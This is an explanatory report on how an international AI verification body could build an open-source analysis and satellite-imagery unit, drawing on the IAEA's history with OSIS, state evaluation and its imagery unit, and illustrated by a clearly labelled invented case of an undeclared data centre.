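# Building an open-source analysis unit inside an international AI verification body

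## What would an open-source unit do in an AI verification body?

An AI verification body, or inspectorate, is a proposed international organisation that would check whether states keep an agreement on artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might cap the computing capacity ("compute") that anyone may use to train a single AI model. The body would receive declarations, which are formal reports from each state on matters such as its large data centres and AI chips, and would send inspectors to the declared sites. It could also study open-source information, which is anything a person can lawfully obtain, free or for a fee, such as company filings, scientific papers, job advertisements and commercial satellite images. (The term is unrelated to open-source software.) An open-source analysis unit ("the unit") would be the body's team for collecting and analysing this information.

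If a state declares twelve large data centres, inspectors can visit all twelve, count the chips and find every figure correct without learning of a thirteenth that the state left out. An open-source analyst might find the thirteenth through local planning notices, but could not tell from outside what machines it contains. The analyst therefore needs the state's declarations, to rule out the many large buildings it has reported properly, and an inspector to check what is inside the others. The analyst can also tell inspectors when a building went up and how much power it can draw, so that they can question a declaration that seems to list too few chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use, already combines declarations, inspections and open-source analysis in this way.

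No organisation does this for AI as of December 2026. There is a small literature of proposals, and most of them give open sources a minor role.

### Proposals for a verification body

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It splits verification into two jobs, confirming that declared uses of compute are what the state claims and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres. For these jobs it describes six largely independent "layers": security features built into the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that record such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. It mentions satellite images and open-source information only as possible supplements to these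 layers, and classes them as less robust.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are also cautious about finding secret sites from outside. In the simplest scheme they describe, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that no chip leaves unnoticed. They would locate compute by following chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They argue that a covert data centre may be hard to spot and that advances in distributed training will let many separate sites work as one, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow and therefore easier to watch. They would still monitor both data centres and the supply chain.

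*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, separates unilateral techniques, which need no help from the state under scrutiny, from cooperative ones. Unilateral techniques can reveal the broad shape of a state's activity, such as its investment in compute or power infrastructure, but little about what the computers are calculating. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they can, open sources lose much of their value, because a small computer room leaves far fewer traces than a large campus.

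Together, these works imply that the unit could not verify an AI agreement by itself and would be best at detecting large new sites. But it could help find unknown sites, where chip-level devices help least because inspectors cannot attach sensors to a building they don't know about. It would also need no new hardware, whereas Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and sensor-based layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress.

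The fullest design for an actual organisation is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours halting the development of superintelligent AI. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set size. Each state would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The first register would be due within 120 days and updated at least every 90 days, and it would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system, and its Information Consolidation division would take in declarations, whistleblowers'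 reports and intelligence from member states.

The Information Consolidation division would mostly receive information that others collect. Scher and colleagues say the body would rely primarily on states for key intelligence. They argue that giving it a self-sufficient intelligence capability would be unprecedented, and that states already have enough reason to watch one another. They include open-source intelligence among the ways to locate existing chips, but assign that search to national intelligence and law-enforcement agencies. Their list of divisions includes no team for collecting open sources, though one would fit naturally in Information Consolidation.

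There is a fair case for adding it. Intelligence services commonly share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, as Scher and colleagues themselves note, which makes it awkward to discuss with the state concerned. A published tender carries no such condition, so the body can show it to everyone. Trust is another reason. *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Lowy Institute, points out that a verifier with leading AI laboratories of its own might go easy on them, or use inspections to spy on rivals. Evidence only from Washington or Beijing would invite the same suspicion, while public records at least let a third country check the work.

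### The politics of 2026

Political leaders and companies talked a lot about international oversight in 2026, but less about inspection. In May, OpenAI expressed support for a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The reported tasks were safety benchmarks, information sharing and policy coordination on high-risk uses, none of which requires declarations or site visits.

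In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). A testing regime examines models, so it does not by itself show whether a state has an undeclared data centre.

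Xinhua reports that the Barbados summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Scher and colleagues think any workable agreement would need the United States and China as parties. In September, those two countries agreed directly with each other to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) mentions no arrangement for checking compliance.

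According to UN News (2025), the UN has an AI forum for governments, companies and scientists, and a scientific panel that gives impartial guidance on risks and opportunities. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported a further step in July. But there is still no organisation with inspectors, and no agreement whose compliance they could check. The technical work is also unfinished. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing. The description below of how a unit would work is therefore a design proposal.

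### The public traces of a large AI project

A data centre with thousands of AI chips needs land, electricity, equipment and staff, and each of these can leave a public record. Analysts use the term "indicator" for an observable sign that an activity covered by the agreement may be under way. The table lists six kinds of trace from which a unit could draw indicators.

| Trace | Where analysts would look | What it can show |
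|---|---|---|
| Construction | Satellite images, planning permits | Where a large building is going up, and how fast |
| Power supply | Grid-connection filings, images of substations | Roughly how much equipment the site could run at most |
| Procurement | Public tenders, notices of contract awards | Who is buying what, and for which delivery date |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, staff profiles | Which skills an organisation is adding, and at which site |
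| Publications | Papers, technical reports, patents | Who works on which methods, and sometimes with how much compute |
| Trade | Customs statistics, shipping records, company filings | Whether chips or related equipment are flowing to a country or firm |

Some of these rows are better supported than others. War on the Rocks describes data centres and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure, and Harack and colleagues say outsiders can observe investments in compute and power. The entries for procurement, hiring and trade are based on what such records ordinarily contain, and a state that wanted to hide a project could keep much of it out of the records.

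As a small example of what publications can show, Scher and colleagues estimated how many people build leading AI models by counting the names on six technical reports and announcements. They found 2,708 contributors: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 in all for three Chinese models. They raised the estimate to about 5,000 because other developers, including Anthropic and xAI, did not publish enough detail to count. This method takes little effort and gives a usable order-of-magnitude estimate. But nearly half of the final figure is an allowance for developers that published too little, and a developer breaking an agreement would also withhold this information.

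Evidence about electricity use needs similar care. The Lowy Institute commentary cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. Detecting those patterns takes measurements over time, which would normally require the operator's cooperation. A grid filing gives only the capacity of the connection, which does not by itself show whether the electricity is for AI or for other computing, such as a bank's servers.

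The larger difficulty is that most of what the unit finds will be innocent. New computing halls are common. Australia, which has no leading AI developer, already hosts 160 data centres and has 90 more in development, according to the Lowy Institute. A site deserves attention when several traces from separate origins point to it and it is missing from the declarations.

### An invented case

In this example, an agreement like the draft by Scher and colleagues is in force and the technical body has an open-source unit. The place, dates and site figures are made up, but the rules and deadlines come from the draft.

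On 2 March an analyst finds a notice on a county government's procurement website. A county-owned company is inviting bids for transformers and cooling equipment for a "computing hall" with a 40-megawatt power supply. The analyst saves a dated copy in case the county changes or removes the page, then looks for reasons to drop the matter, since local governments sometimes announce projects that nobody builds. The company register supports the notice by showing that the firm exists and has bought land, but the tender and the filing both come from the same company, so they count as little more than one source.

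Satellite images provide independent evidence, so the unit buys two from a commercial supplier. The October image shows a bare field. The one from late February shows foundations for a long building and an early-stage substation beside it, which confirms that the project is real. The unit can use the size of the hall and its power supply to estimate, with wide margins of error, how many chips it might eventually hold. Even the low end of the estimate is hundreds of times the 16-chip limit for undeclared clusters.

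Next the analyst searches the state's register of chip clusters and finds nothing at that address or under that company's name. The state has broken no rule yet, because the draft requires states to register chips and a half-built hall has none. The register may also be almost 90 days old, and the company may intend to fill the hall with ordinary servers that the agreement does not cover.

The unit writes a two-page note that sets out what the analysts saw, attaches the copies, gives the estimate with its range, and lists the innocent explanations and the evidence that would tell them apart. One simple test is whether the state gave notice of the delivery. The draft obliges states to give 14 days' notice before they move AI chips, so a delivery without notice would be a breach. A colleague who took no part in the search looks for flaws in the note, and the head of the unit then sends it to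 the Director-General, who runs the technical body.

So far, the unit alone has decided where to search, whether a record is genuine, how confident to be, and whether the finding merits a note. It does not decide whether the state has violated the agreement or whether anyone should contact the state. An analyst who phoned the county company to ask about the hall would be making that second decision for everyone, and would also warn the company.

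The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides how to respond. Based on such an analysis, it can request more information, propose a challenge inspection (a visit to a suspected site at short notice), or take no action. In this example, it asks the state a question and allows five days for an answer, the same time the draft gives a state when another member raises a concern. On the fourth day, the state replies that the hall is a commercial cloud centre, that its first AI chips will arrive in June, and that it will register them then.

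The answer goes back to the unit, which can now test it. In April the county publishes a contract award to a server supplier. In June the state gives notice of a chip transfer, and a new image shows cooling units on the roof. The July register lists the hall with a chip count consistent with its power supply, and inspectors count the chips on their first visit. The unit closes the file but keeps it, because the hall may expand.

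If the state had refused to answer, the council could have called a challenge inspection, and the state would have had to open the site within 24 hours. Members can face at most 20 such inspections a year, so the council would want more evidence than a tender and two photographs before using one. The council must also agree by consensus, so if the hall were in the United States or China, that state could block the visit with its own vote. The body would then have to rely on the unit's note and whatever intelligence the other power chose to share.

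## How did the IAEA come to collect and analyse open sources?

For its first decades, the IAEA's inspectorate worked as an auditor. States reported their nuclear material, and inspectors counted, measured and sealed it to check the reports. The weakness of this method became clear in Iraq in 1991. Inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's declared material at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier visits had not covered.

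In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme called "93+2" because it was meant to take two years. The IAEA could make some of the reforms under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, which came with the Model Additional Protocol that its board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts the protocol must also declare, among other things, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture and export of certain equipment, and its plans for new nuclear infrastructure. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an additional protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

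The new declarations gave analysts much more to compare with public records, which the IAEA had already begun collecting. *OSIS 2.0* (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, 2018) dates the agency's internal database of public material, the Open Source Information System (OSIS), to the mid-1990s. In 1997, alongside the protocol, the IAEA set up a centre of expertise for collecting and analysing information. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009), in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA Department*, write that the centre was housed in a division that had until then processed states' accounting data and looked after the safeguards department's computers. With voluntary help from member states, the division bought software, built databases, retrained some staff and hired people with other analytical skills.

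That division, now called the Division of Information Management (SGIM), handles what states declare, what inspectors bring back and all other relevant information (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024, *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection*). An AI body could sensibly copy this arrangement, because an open-source finding means little until someone compares it with a declaration.

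Barletta and colleagues considered the IAEA's open-source capability robust by 2009, after 15 years of continual development. Working habits may have changed more slowly than the rules. Arms Control Wonk (2010) quotes a report that mentions concerns that inspectors had not fully moved from checking a narrow range of information to considering a state as a whole, and that some offices restricted access to vital compliance information too tightly.

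### What the analysts produce

Most of the open-source work feeds into state evaluation, the IAEA's review of everything it knows about one state's nuclear activities. The IAEA introduced these reviews in the late 1990s and typically repeats them every year. Evaluators compare accounting reports, declarations, inspection findings, environmental samples, satellite images and open sources to find inconsistencies. The table lists the main open-source products that Barletta and colleagues describe.

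| Product | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| State files, more than 100 a year | Political, economic, legal and security background, with scientific and technical material on the state's nuclear work | The state evaluation |
| Reviews of declarations | Public evidence on research, equipment, trade and future plans | Testing whether an Additional Protocol declaration is complete and consistent |
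| Focused reports | Research on one question, often in technical literature in languages other than English | Settling a specific doubt about a state or a topic |
| Inspection support | Material gathered for a particular visit | Planning the visit and assessing its findings |
| Procurement research | Evidence of illicit buying that crosses several countries' borders | Understanding supply networks |
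| Daily highlights | The most relevant new items | Keeping the whole safeguards department up to date |

The reviews of declarations rely on open sources more than the other products do, because inspectors cannot measure a research programme or a ten-year construction plan the way they measure uranium. For example, if a state declares no work on enrichment but its engineers publish papers on centrifuge rotors, the papers give the IAEA a reason to ask the state about them. An AI body would face the same problem with any declaration of planned data centres, because there is nothing to inspect until building starts.

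The procurement research, which began in the early 2000s, cannot be organised by country like the state files. A network may buy in one country, ship through a second and deliver to a third, and each transaction can look ordinary in the file for that country. AI chips that reach a buyer through intermediaries would pose the same difficulty, so an AI unit would need at least one analyst who follows goods and companies across borders.

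For the daily highlights, search software filtered thousands of items and analysts read hundreds of them each day. The analysts put the most urgent items into an email newsletter, sent others to colleagues who needed them, and added items to OSIS, which all safeguards staff could search. The newsletter was still going out every working day when the IAEA published its *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a plan for outside partners that lists where the department needs help.

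*Collection, Analysis, and Dissemination of Open Source News and Analysis for Safeguards* (Khaled, Reed and colleagues, 2014) describes the work of the State Factors Analysis Section, the part of SGIM responsible for news. Its analysts drew on local media, press releases, parliamentary records and commentary by non-governmental organisations. They assessed each item for accuracy, bias and relevance, and sent it with their assessment to the team evaluating the state. The evaluators could then judge how far to trust a report, which matters if they later want to raise it with a government.

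### Why absence is harder to prove than a correct account

Inspectors auditing declared material have a list of it, so they can check a sample of the items and calculate how likely they were to catch a discrepancy of a given size. Nobody has a list of undeclared sites, so when a search finds nothing, there may be nothing to find, or the search may have missed a site.

A clean search result lowers the chance that a state is hiding a site but does not rule it out. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 states are each hiding a site, and that a search of public records catches 60% of hidden sites and raises no false alarms. The search finds three sites. Two of the 97 states with a clean result are still hiding one, so the risk for any one of the 97 has fallen from 5% to about 2%. A second clean result, from a search with the same success rate but different evidence, would reduce it to about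 0.8%. Reading the same records again would leave it at about 2%, because a site missing from them the first time would still be missing.

The 60% is the weak point in the calculation, because nobody knows how many sites the searches missed and so nobody knows the true figure. This is one reason state evaluation combines many kinds of evidence, and why an open-source file with nothing suspicious in it cannot by itself support the conclusion that a state is hiding nothing.

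The IAEA narrows its search by working out what a secret programme would need. Its staff map "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped define a model undeclared facility, with standard processing times and a list of the equipment, industry and knowledge it would require. Staff then estimate whether each path would take a particular state up to two years, two to five years, or longer. They give the most attention to short paths and those with the most sensitive material.

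The department sets targets for detecting the undeclared steps on a path and tries to meet them through visits and work at headquarters, including collecting and analysing information. The IAEA reports that by mid-2025 the department had used this method to develop or update its approaches for 45 states. An open-source analyst can therefore look for signs of a particular process in a particular country, which is far easier than looking for anything suspicious anywhere.

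No one has produced an agreed equivalent for AI, but a first version would not be hard to draft. A state that wanted undeclared compute could smuggle chips in, make its own, divert them from a declared site or rent them abroad under another name. Analysts would need different searches for each route, and could rule out some routes for a state without advanced chip factories. The estimates would go out of date much faster than nuclear ones, because chips and training methods change within months.

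### How an item enters OSIS

Analysts maintain a list of keywords for the nuclear fuel cycle and related technologies and materials. OSIS uses the list to search the web for news, government publications, company announcements, social media posts, blogs and scientific papers, and it can also collect photographs, video and audio. New material arrives twice a day, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026).

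OSIS then tags each item with the countries it concerns, any facility it mentions, the author or publisher, and the relevant part of the fuel cycle. A machine-learning model ranks the item by its predicted relevance to safeguards. An analyst then checks the item, corrects any wrong tags, and confirms or discards it. Each analyst is responsible for a set of countries and must keep the entries for those countries accurate. Krawec says the work takes between five minutes and an hour a day, depending on the analyst's duties.

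In the 1990s most of these steps were manual. Staff searched the internet, saved pages as PDF files and ran small programs to load them into the database. In 2016 SGIM began a project to automate more of this work, and in early 2018 it launched OSIS 2.0, which it had developed in-house. The new version collected and formatted files automatically, gave analysts a shared workspace, and made it easier to sort items and send them to colleagues.

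Skoeld and colleagues thought it essential to keep analysts involved in deciding whether an item was relevant, how to categorise it, and who else should receive it. They also asked how far automation could go before the results became less reliable. Software now plays a larger part in the first two decisions, proposing relevance rankings and tags for the analyst to approve or correct. The analyst still has control, but accepting a plausible suggestion is easier than making an unaided judgement, and an analyst in a hurry may never reach the items that the software ranked low.

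The number of items makes this a practical worry. According to the IAEA (2018), a wider modernisation of the safeguards computer systems, which ran from 2015 to 2018 and cost €41 million, raised the number of open-source items collected from tens of thousands a year to 140 million. That is about 384,000 a day. If analysts together read 500 items a day, they would see roughly one in 770. The software therefore does most of the selecting, so an AI unit with a similar system should regularly have someone read a random sample of the items the software rejects.

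Barletta and colleagues noted that common search engines reached only a small fraction of the available information, so the IAEA also paid for scientific and technical databases and bought software to find pages that search engines had not indexed. They were also concerned that the unit be able to find its earlier evidence and reasoning, because a new fact may change the meaning of an old one and reopen a question years after analysts considered it settled. Old records can be hard to retrieve, and in its 2022–2023 plan the IAEA foresaw that it might need help recovering data from obsolete computer systems.

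Krawec proposes an "OSIS for AI", a public database of model releases, research papers, patents, company disclosures and shipping data on computing hardware, tagged by country, company, model and hardware. Independent researchers could build it without the consent of any state or developer, and she rates it as highly feasible. It would be a useful start, and a future inspectorate could take it over or learn from its builders' mistakes. But the builders could not compare the entries with confidential declarations, so they could do only the collecting part of SGIM's work.

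### Open-source work in 2026

The division's development plans for 2022–2023 covered satellite imagery, information analysis, environmental sampling, statistics and the handling of states' declarations. The State Factors Analysis Section was still responsible for open sources across the department. It wanted better automatic collection, access to more paid databases, more non-English material, and better tools for trade data and scientific papers.

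Several of these needs reappear in the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which the agency published in January to show partners where it needs outside support. The first is to process and interpret multilingual information efficiently, including on the department's air-gapped network, which has no internet connection, so staff cannot use online translation services there. The IAEA was already evaluating machine translation in 2009, and the 2022–2023 plan described the need in almost the same words as the 2026 document, so a new body should expect secure translation to take more effort than buying a good translation program.

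Documents are also difficult to search because they arrive in many formats, including scans, and the department wants better software to turn them into searchable text. It also wants to keep up with nuclear trade, compare large volumes of data for changes and inconsistencies, and combine information about places, such as satellite images and inspection results, on shared maps.

Two larger projects span these needs. "SGAi" is meant to find uses for artificial intelligence in safeguards and set rules for using it responsibly. As a start, the department introduced an offline chatbot based on a language model in the year to June 2025, though the IAEA describes its use mainly as administrative support. "SGLake" is a plan for a secure platform that would bring together data now scattered across different systems, with common rules for managing it. It addresses an older problem, as people were already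 complaining around 2010 that information was stuck in separate offices.

The department marks 17 needs as top priorities for outside support in 2026, and none of them is an information-collection need. The IAEA's *Top Priority Capabilities Update for 2024-2025* (2024) did include the ability to collect, process and analyse safeguards information. Open sources have probably not lost importance, because the 2026 list ranks needs for outside help rather than the value of the work, and its top priorities include advanced analytical tools, data sharing and automation, which would serve the same analysts.

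### Evidence that open sources change inspections

The clearest case of open sources directly changing where inspectors went and what they asked dates from 2004. That year the IAEA noticed that papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority pointed to nuclear experiments that Egypt had not reported. The agency raised the matter with Egypt, inspectors visited the sites and took samples, and Egypt acknowledged that it should have reported some of the material and activities. The Director General described the episode to the IAEA's board in February 2005. But the experiments were small and the scientists had published them, so the case provides little evidence of how well the method works against a state that controls what its researchers publish.

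A recent case in Iran is less conclusive. According to the IAEA (2026), the agency told Iran on 6 February 2026 that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle activity around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that held enriched uranium. PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that the agency had turned to such images because it had no direct access to the sites. The agency could raise the vehicle activity with Iran, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles carried or send inspectors to check.

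There appears to be no published measure of how much the work contributes overall. The figure of 140 million items measures only volume, and most of the items may be worthless. The IAEA said in 2025 that new tools for prioritising open-source information had improved efficiency and effectiveness, but gave no figures. Its 2026 priorities include getting better at measuring the safeguards department's performance, which suggests that the agency is not satisfied with what it can measure now. Confidentiality may partly explain the lack of published evidence, because states could also use a list of successful leads to learn what to hide.

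An AI body could collect better evidence from the start. For each lead, its unit could record whether it prompted a question to a state, a visit or a corrected declaration, and whether another source had already raised the same point. It could then publish the totals without naming states. The unit could also hide test items in the incoming material to see how many its software and analysts catch. This would give at least a rough estimate of the detection rate, which is only an assumption in the sum above.

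## How did the IAEA build its satellite imagery unit?

A dispute with North Korea in the early 1990s showed the IAEA how awkward it was to depend on other people's satellites. The agency's tests on plutonium samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium on three occasions, although it had declared only one. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites it believed held nuclear waste. North Korea accused IAEA officials of acting on intelligence the United States had fabricated, and announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

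In a report from the late 1990s, *Possible Applications of Commercial Satellite Imagery for International Safeguards*, Jasani, Richter and colleagues concluded that the IAEA needed to acquire information itself. They thought images from France's SPOT satellites and some Russian data could have supported the agency's request. Anyone could buy those images, so the IAEA could have studied them in detail, which it could not do with secret American images.

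In 1993 and 1994 the Director General's standing advisory group on safeguards recommended that the IAEA assess whether commercial satellite images would be useful, feasible, affordable and acceptable, and the agency included this in its 93+2 reforms. According to Jasani and colleagues, Director General Hans Blix argued in 1995 that it would be unreasonable for the IAEA to do without a type of information that anyone could buy. He preferred to get the images from several sources, or from an international satellite agency.

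The main obstacle was image quality. An image's resolution is roughly the size of the smallest object it shows separately, and SPOT-1, launched in 1986, had a resolution of 10 metres. That was enough to detect a mine or a large nuclear complex under construction, according to *Space-Borne Remote Sensing Data Capabilities to Support Safeguards Needs*, a survey by IAEA staff (Lafitte, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). Ikonos, an American satellite launched on 24 September 1999, was the first to provide commercial images with a resolution of about one metre. Analysts could use these images to follow most kinds of nuclear facility throughout their life and to look for details such as chimneys, cooling systems, electrical switchyards and shipping containers.

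### The blueprint of January 2000

Four months after the Ikonos launch, Andersson (2000), in *IAEA Safeguards*, set out how the IAEA could build an imagery unit and what it would cost. Few such cost estimates are public. Sweden paid for the study through its Member State Support Programme, a voluntary national programme that gives the IAEA money, experts, research or equipment for safeguards. Andersson worked for SSC Satellitbild, a Swedish satellite imagery company, and reviewed his figures with the IAEA in December 1998 and July 1999. Ikonos had not yet launched at either review, so his prices for one-metre images were untested.

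Andersson proposed four work areas, each run by one person. One analyst would compile dossiers on specific questions about nuclear sites, and another would prepare maps and reference images for inspection trips. A third would monitor wider regions for changes and look for undeclared facilities. The fourth would choose, buy and catalogue the images. He wanted this person to lead the team, because the job involved most of the budget and outside contacts.

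Much of the unit's work would be answering requests from inspectors and managers about particular sites. Andersson also gave it a proactive role. It could check suspect areas at random until it had covered them all, run a campaign on one sensitive step in weapons production, or follow up leads from other open sources. He advised starting with reference images and checks of information the IAEA already had, because these would give inspectors something usable early. Starting there also makes sense as training, since an inspector who visits the site can tell the analyst what the image showed.

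Andersson left open whether the IAEA should have one central unit or one for each operations division, which each inspect a different group of states. A central unit would need fewer people and computers, and every case would benefit from the whole team's experience. But the IAEA restricts which divisions may see a state's information, and a central team would see every state's. It might also get more requests than it could handle at busy times. Separate units would avoid these problems but duplicate staff, some of whom might not have enough to do. Andersson thought the IAEA could decide after its first trials, though his figures supported a single larger unit.

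The unit could be small because the suppliers would search the catalogues, choose the satellites, deliver cloud-free images and correct distortions, which Andersson expected to add about 30% to the price. The IAEA's own analysts would enhance and interpret the images, since people who knew nuclear sites were likely to learn more from them than general specialists.

This arrangement carries a security risk, because a supplier that knows the IAEA is the customer also knows which places it is looking at. Andersson wanted only a few people at each supplier to know who the customer was. He also worried that someone might erase an object from an image, move it or change the image's date. To catch this, he proposed buying some images of the same places from a second supplier and making unannounced visits to the first. An AI verification body would need similar precautions, particularly if it bought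 images from companies based in a state it inspects.

The IAEA would build the unit in three phases. The first would be 6 to 12 months of pilot studies. In the second, a pre-operational phase of one to two years, the team would write its procedures, train staff and test the whole workflow. Full operations would begin after three years. Andersson recommended a review at the end of each phase, and preferably every six months.

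He estimated that three pilot studies would cost $166,700 in total, about 12% of the middle-sized unit's annual cost. Consultants would act as the image analysts, while at least three inspectors would use the results in the field and report on them. The consultants' time would cost $70,600 and the images $69,000, and the rest would pay for laboratory use, travel and software. An AI body could run a similar low-cost pilot to find out whether inspectors use the images before it hires permanent staff.

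### What the three sizes would cost

Andersson costed the unit at three sizes, which he called Reduced, Phase 1 and Enlarged. All amounts in the table are in US dollars of the time.

| | Small (Reduced) | Middle (Phase 1) | Large (Enlarged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Tasks a year | about 80 | about 145 | about 190 |
| Images a year | 121 | 244 | 297 |
| Cost of images | 444,000 | 902,000 | 1,030,000 |
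| Processing and analysis | 310,000 | 430,000 | 550,000 |
| Computers and maintenance | 33,000 | 50,000 | 61,000 |
| Training and development | 54,000 | 55,000 | 59,000 |
| Total a year | 841,000 | 1,437,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Share of 1996 safeguards costs | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Images take about 63% of the middle budget, at roughly $3,700 each. Processing and analysis, mainly staff costs, take 30%. Yet Andersson concluded that the number of staff would be the main limit on output. Each task would occupy one person for about a week, so buying more images would add little finished work unless the unit also hired someone to interpret them.

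The small unit would save money partly by searching fewer areas for undeclared facilities and activities, fewer than 10 a year compared with about 40 for the middle unit. These searches make up about half of the tasks it drops. Each member of the small unit would also finish fewer tasks, about 0.7 a week instead of 0.9, because management and other chores would be shared among fewer people. An AI body with a minimal imagery team would probably cut these searches first too, because inspectors will keep asking for maps of the sites they are about to visit, but no one will request a search for a site they don't know about.

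The true cost would have been somewhat higher because these totals leave out extra office space, ordinary office equipment and general technical support, and are based on member states providing most of the training for free. Andersson also suggested asking governments to provide and pay for two specialists, known as cost-free experts, during the early years. But he assumed that the IAEA could negotiate discounts of 10% to 40% on images, and stressed that much depended on tough bargaining.

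Andersson advised against running an operational unit with fewer than three professionals. The work requires people who can buy images, process them, interpret them, manage databases and understand nuclear safeguards, and he thought it unlikely that one person would have all these skills. A very small team also stops working when someone travels or falls ill. He thought that one or two people could still run a trial, but that the IAEA might do better to outsource the whole task to an existing remote-sensing organisation. His own employer was in that business, so he was not a disinterested adviser on this point, though the argument about skills and absences holds whoever makes it. (A later section discusses the choice between staff and contractors more generally.)

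The blueprint has less evidence on whether the unit would be worth its cost. An earlier phase of the study had estimated savings from fewer inspections, but Andersson did not examine the benefits again in detail. His cost estimates are therefore more useful to an AI verification body than his argument for funding the unit.

### What the IAEA built

According to Pabian (2015), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*, the IAEA set up a Satellite Imagery Analysis Unit in 2001 so that it could independently analyse images and combine them with other information. The unit was in-house, as Andersson had recommended for a unit of three or more.

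The unit's tasks also resemble the ones he proposed. *Completing the picture* (Quevenco, 2016) lists four routine uses of satellite images: checking information that states supply, planning inspections, monitoring known sites for changes, and identifying possible undeclared activities. It quotes Karen Steinmaus, then head of the IAEA's State Infrastructure Analysis Section, who described imagery as especially important for places where the agency has no access.

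Neither Quevenco nor Lafitte and colleagues state how many analysts the IAEA employs, so it is hard to check Andersson's staffing figures against actual practice. In 2023 the IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images, about six times as many as Andersson expected the largest unit to use in a year. At his rate of about 60 images per person, analyzing them would have required almost 30 analysts. That figure illustrates the growth but is a poor estimate of actual staffing, because an analyst who already knows a site can check a new image of it much faster than the first one.

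The choice of images has also widened. Andersson budgeted for a mixture of images from SPOT and from Indian, Russian, American and Canadian satellites, with Ikonos supplying some of the sharpest. By 2021 hundreds of earth-observation sensors were in orbit. Lafitte and colleagues discuss images from companies such as Maxar and Airbus with a resolution of 30 to 50 centimetres, sharp enough for analysts to measure a building's height or tell one type of nuclear container from another. Planet had more than 180 satellites and could photograph some places several times a day, in less detail. The American Landsat and European Sentinel-2 satellites provided coarser images for free.

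The unit has continued to rely on outside help long after it was set up. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013* listed commercial satellite imagery among 24 projects for which the safeguards department sought member states' support. Ten years later, imagery analysis was one of 26 areas of work in the IAEA's 2022–2023 programme that needed extrabudgetary support, meaning voluntary help beyond the compulsory contributions that make up the regular budget.

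The funding shortage had also grown. The IAEA put the unfunded part of its nuclear verification programme at €45.7 million for 2018–2019 and €69.1 million for 2022–2023. These figures cover all verification work, so they do not show how much the imagery unit lacked. But they suggest that an AI body should not assume its regular budget will replace voluntary contributions after the first few years.

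### Watching places that inspectors cannot enter

The need for independent images first became obvious in the case of North Korea, and monitoring the country later became one of their main uses. The IAEA cannot carry out inspections there, so it uses satellite images to follow developments at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Quevenco reports that analysts also use the images to keep a detailed plan up to date, so that inspectors would know what to monitor and verify if North Korea let them return. An AI body could prepare in the same way for a state that has suspended inspections or not yet joined the agreement.

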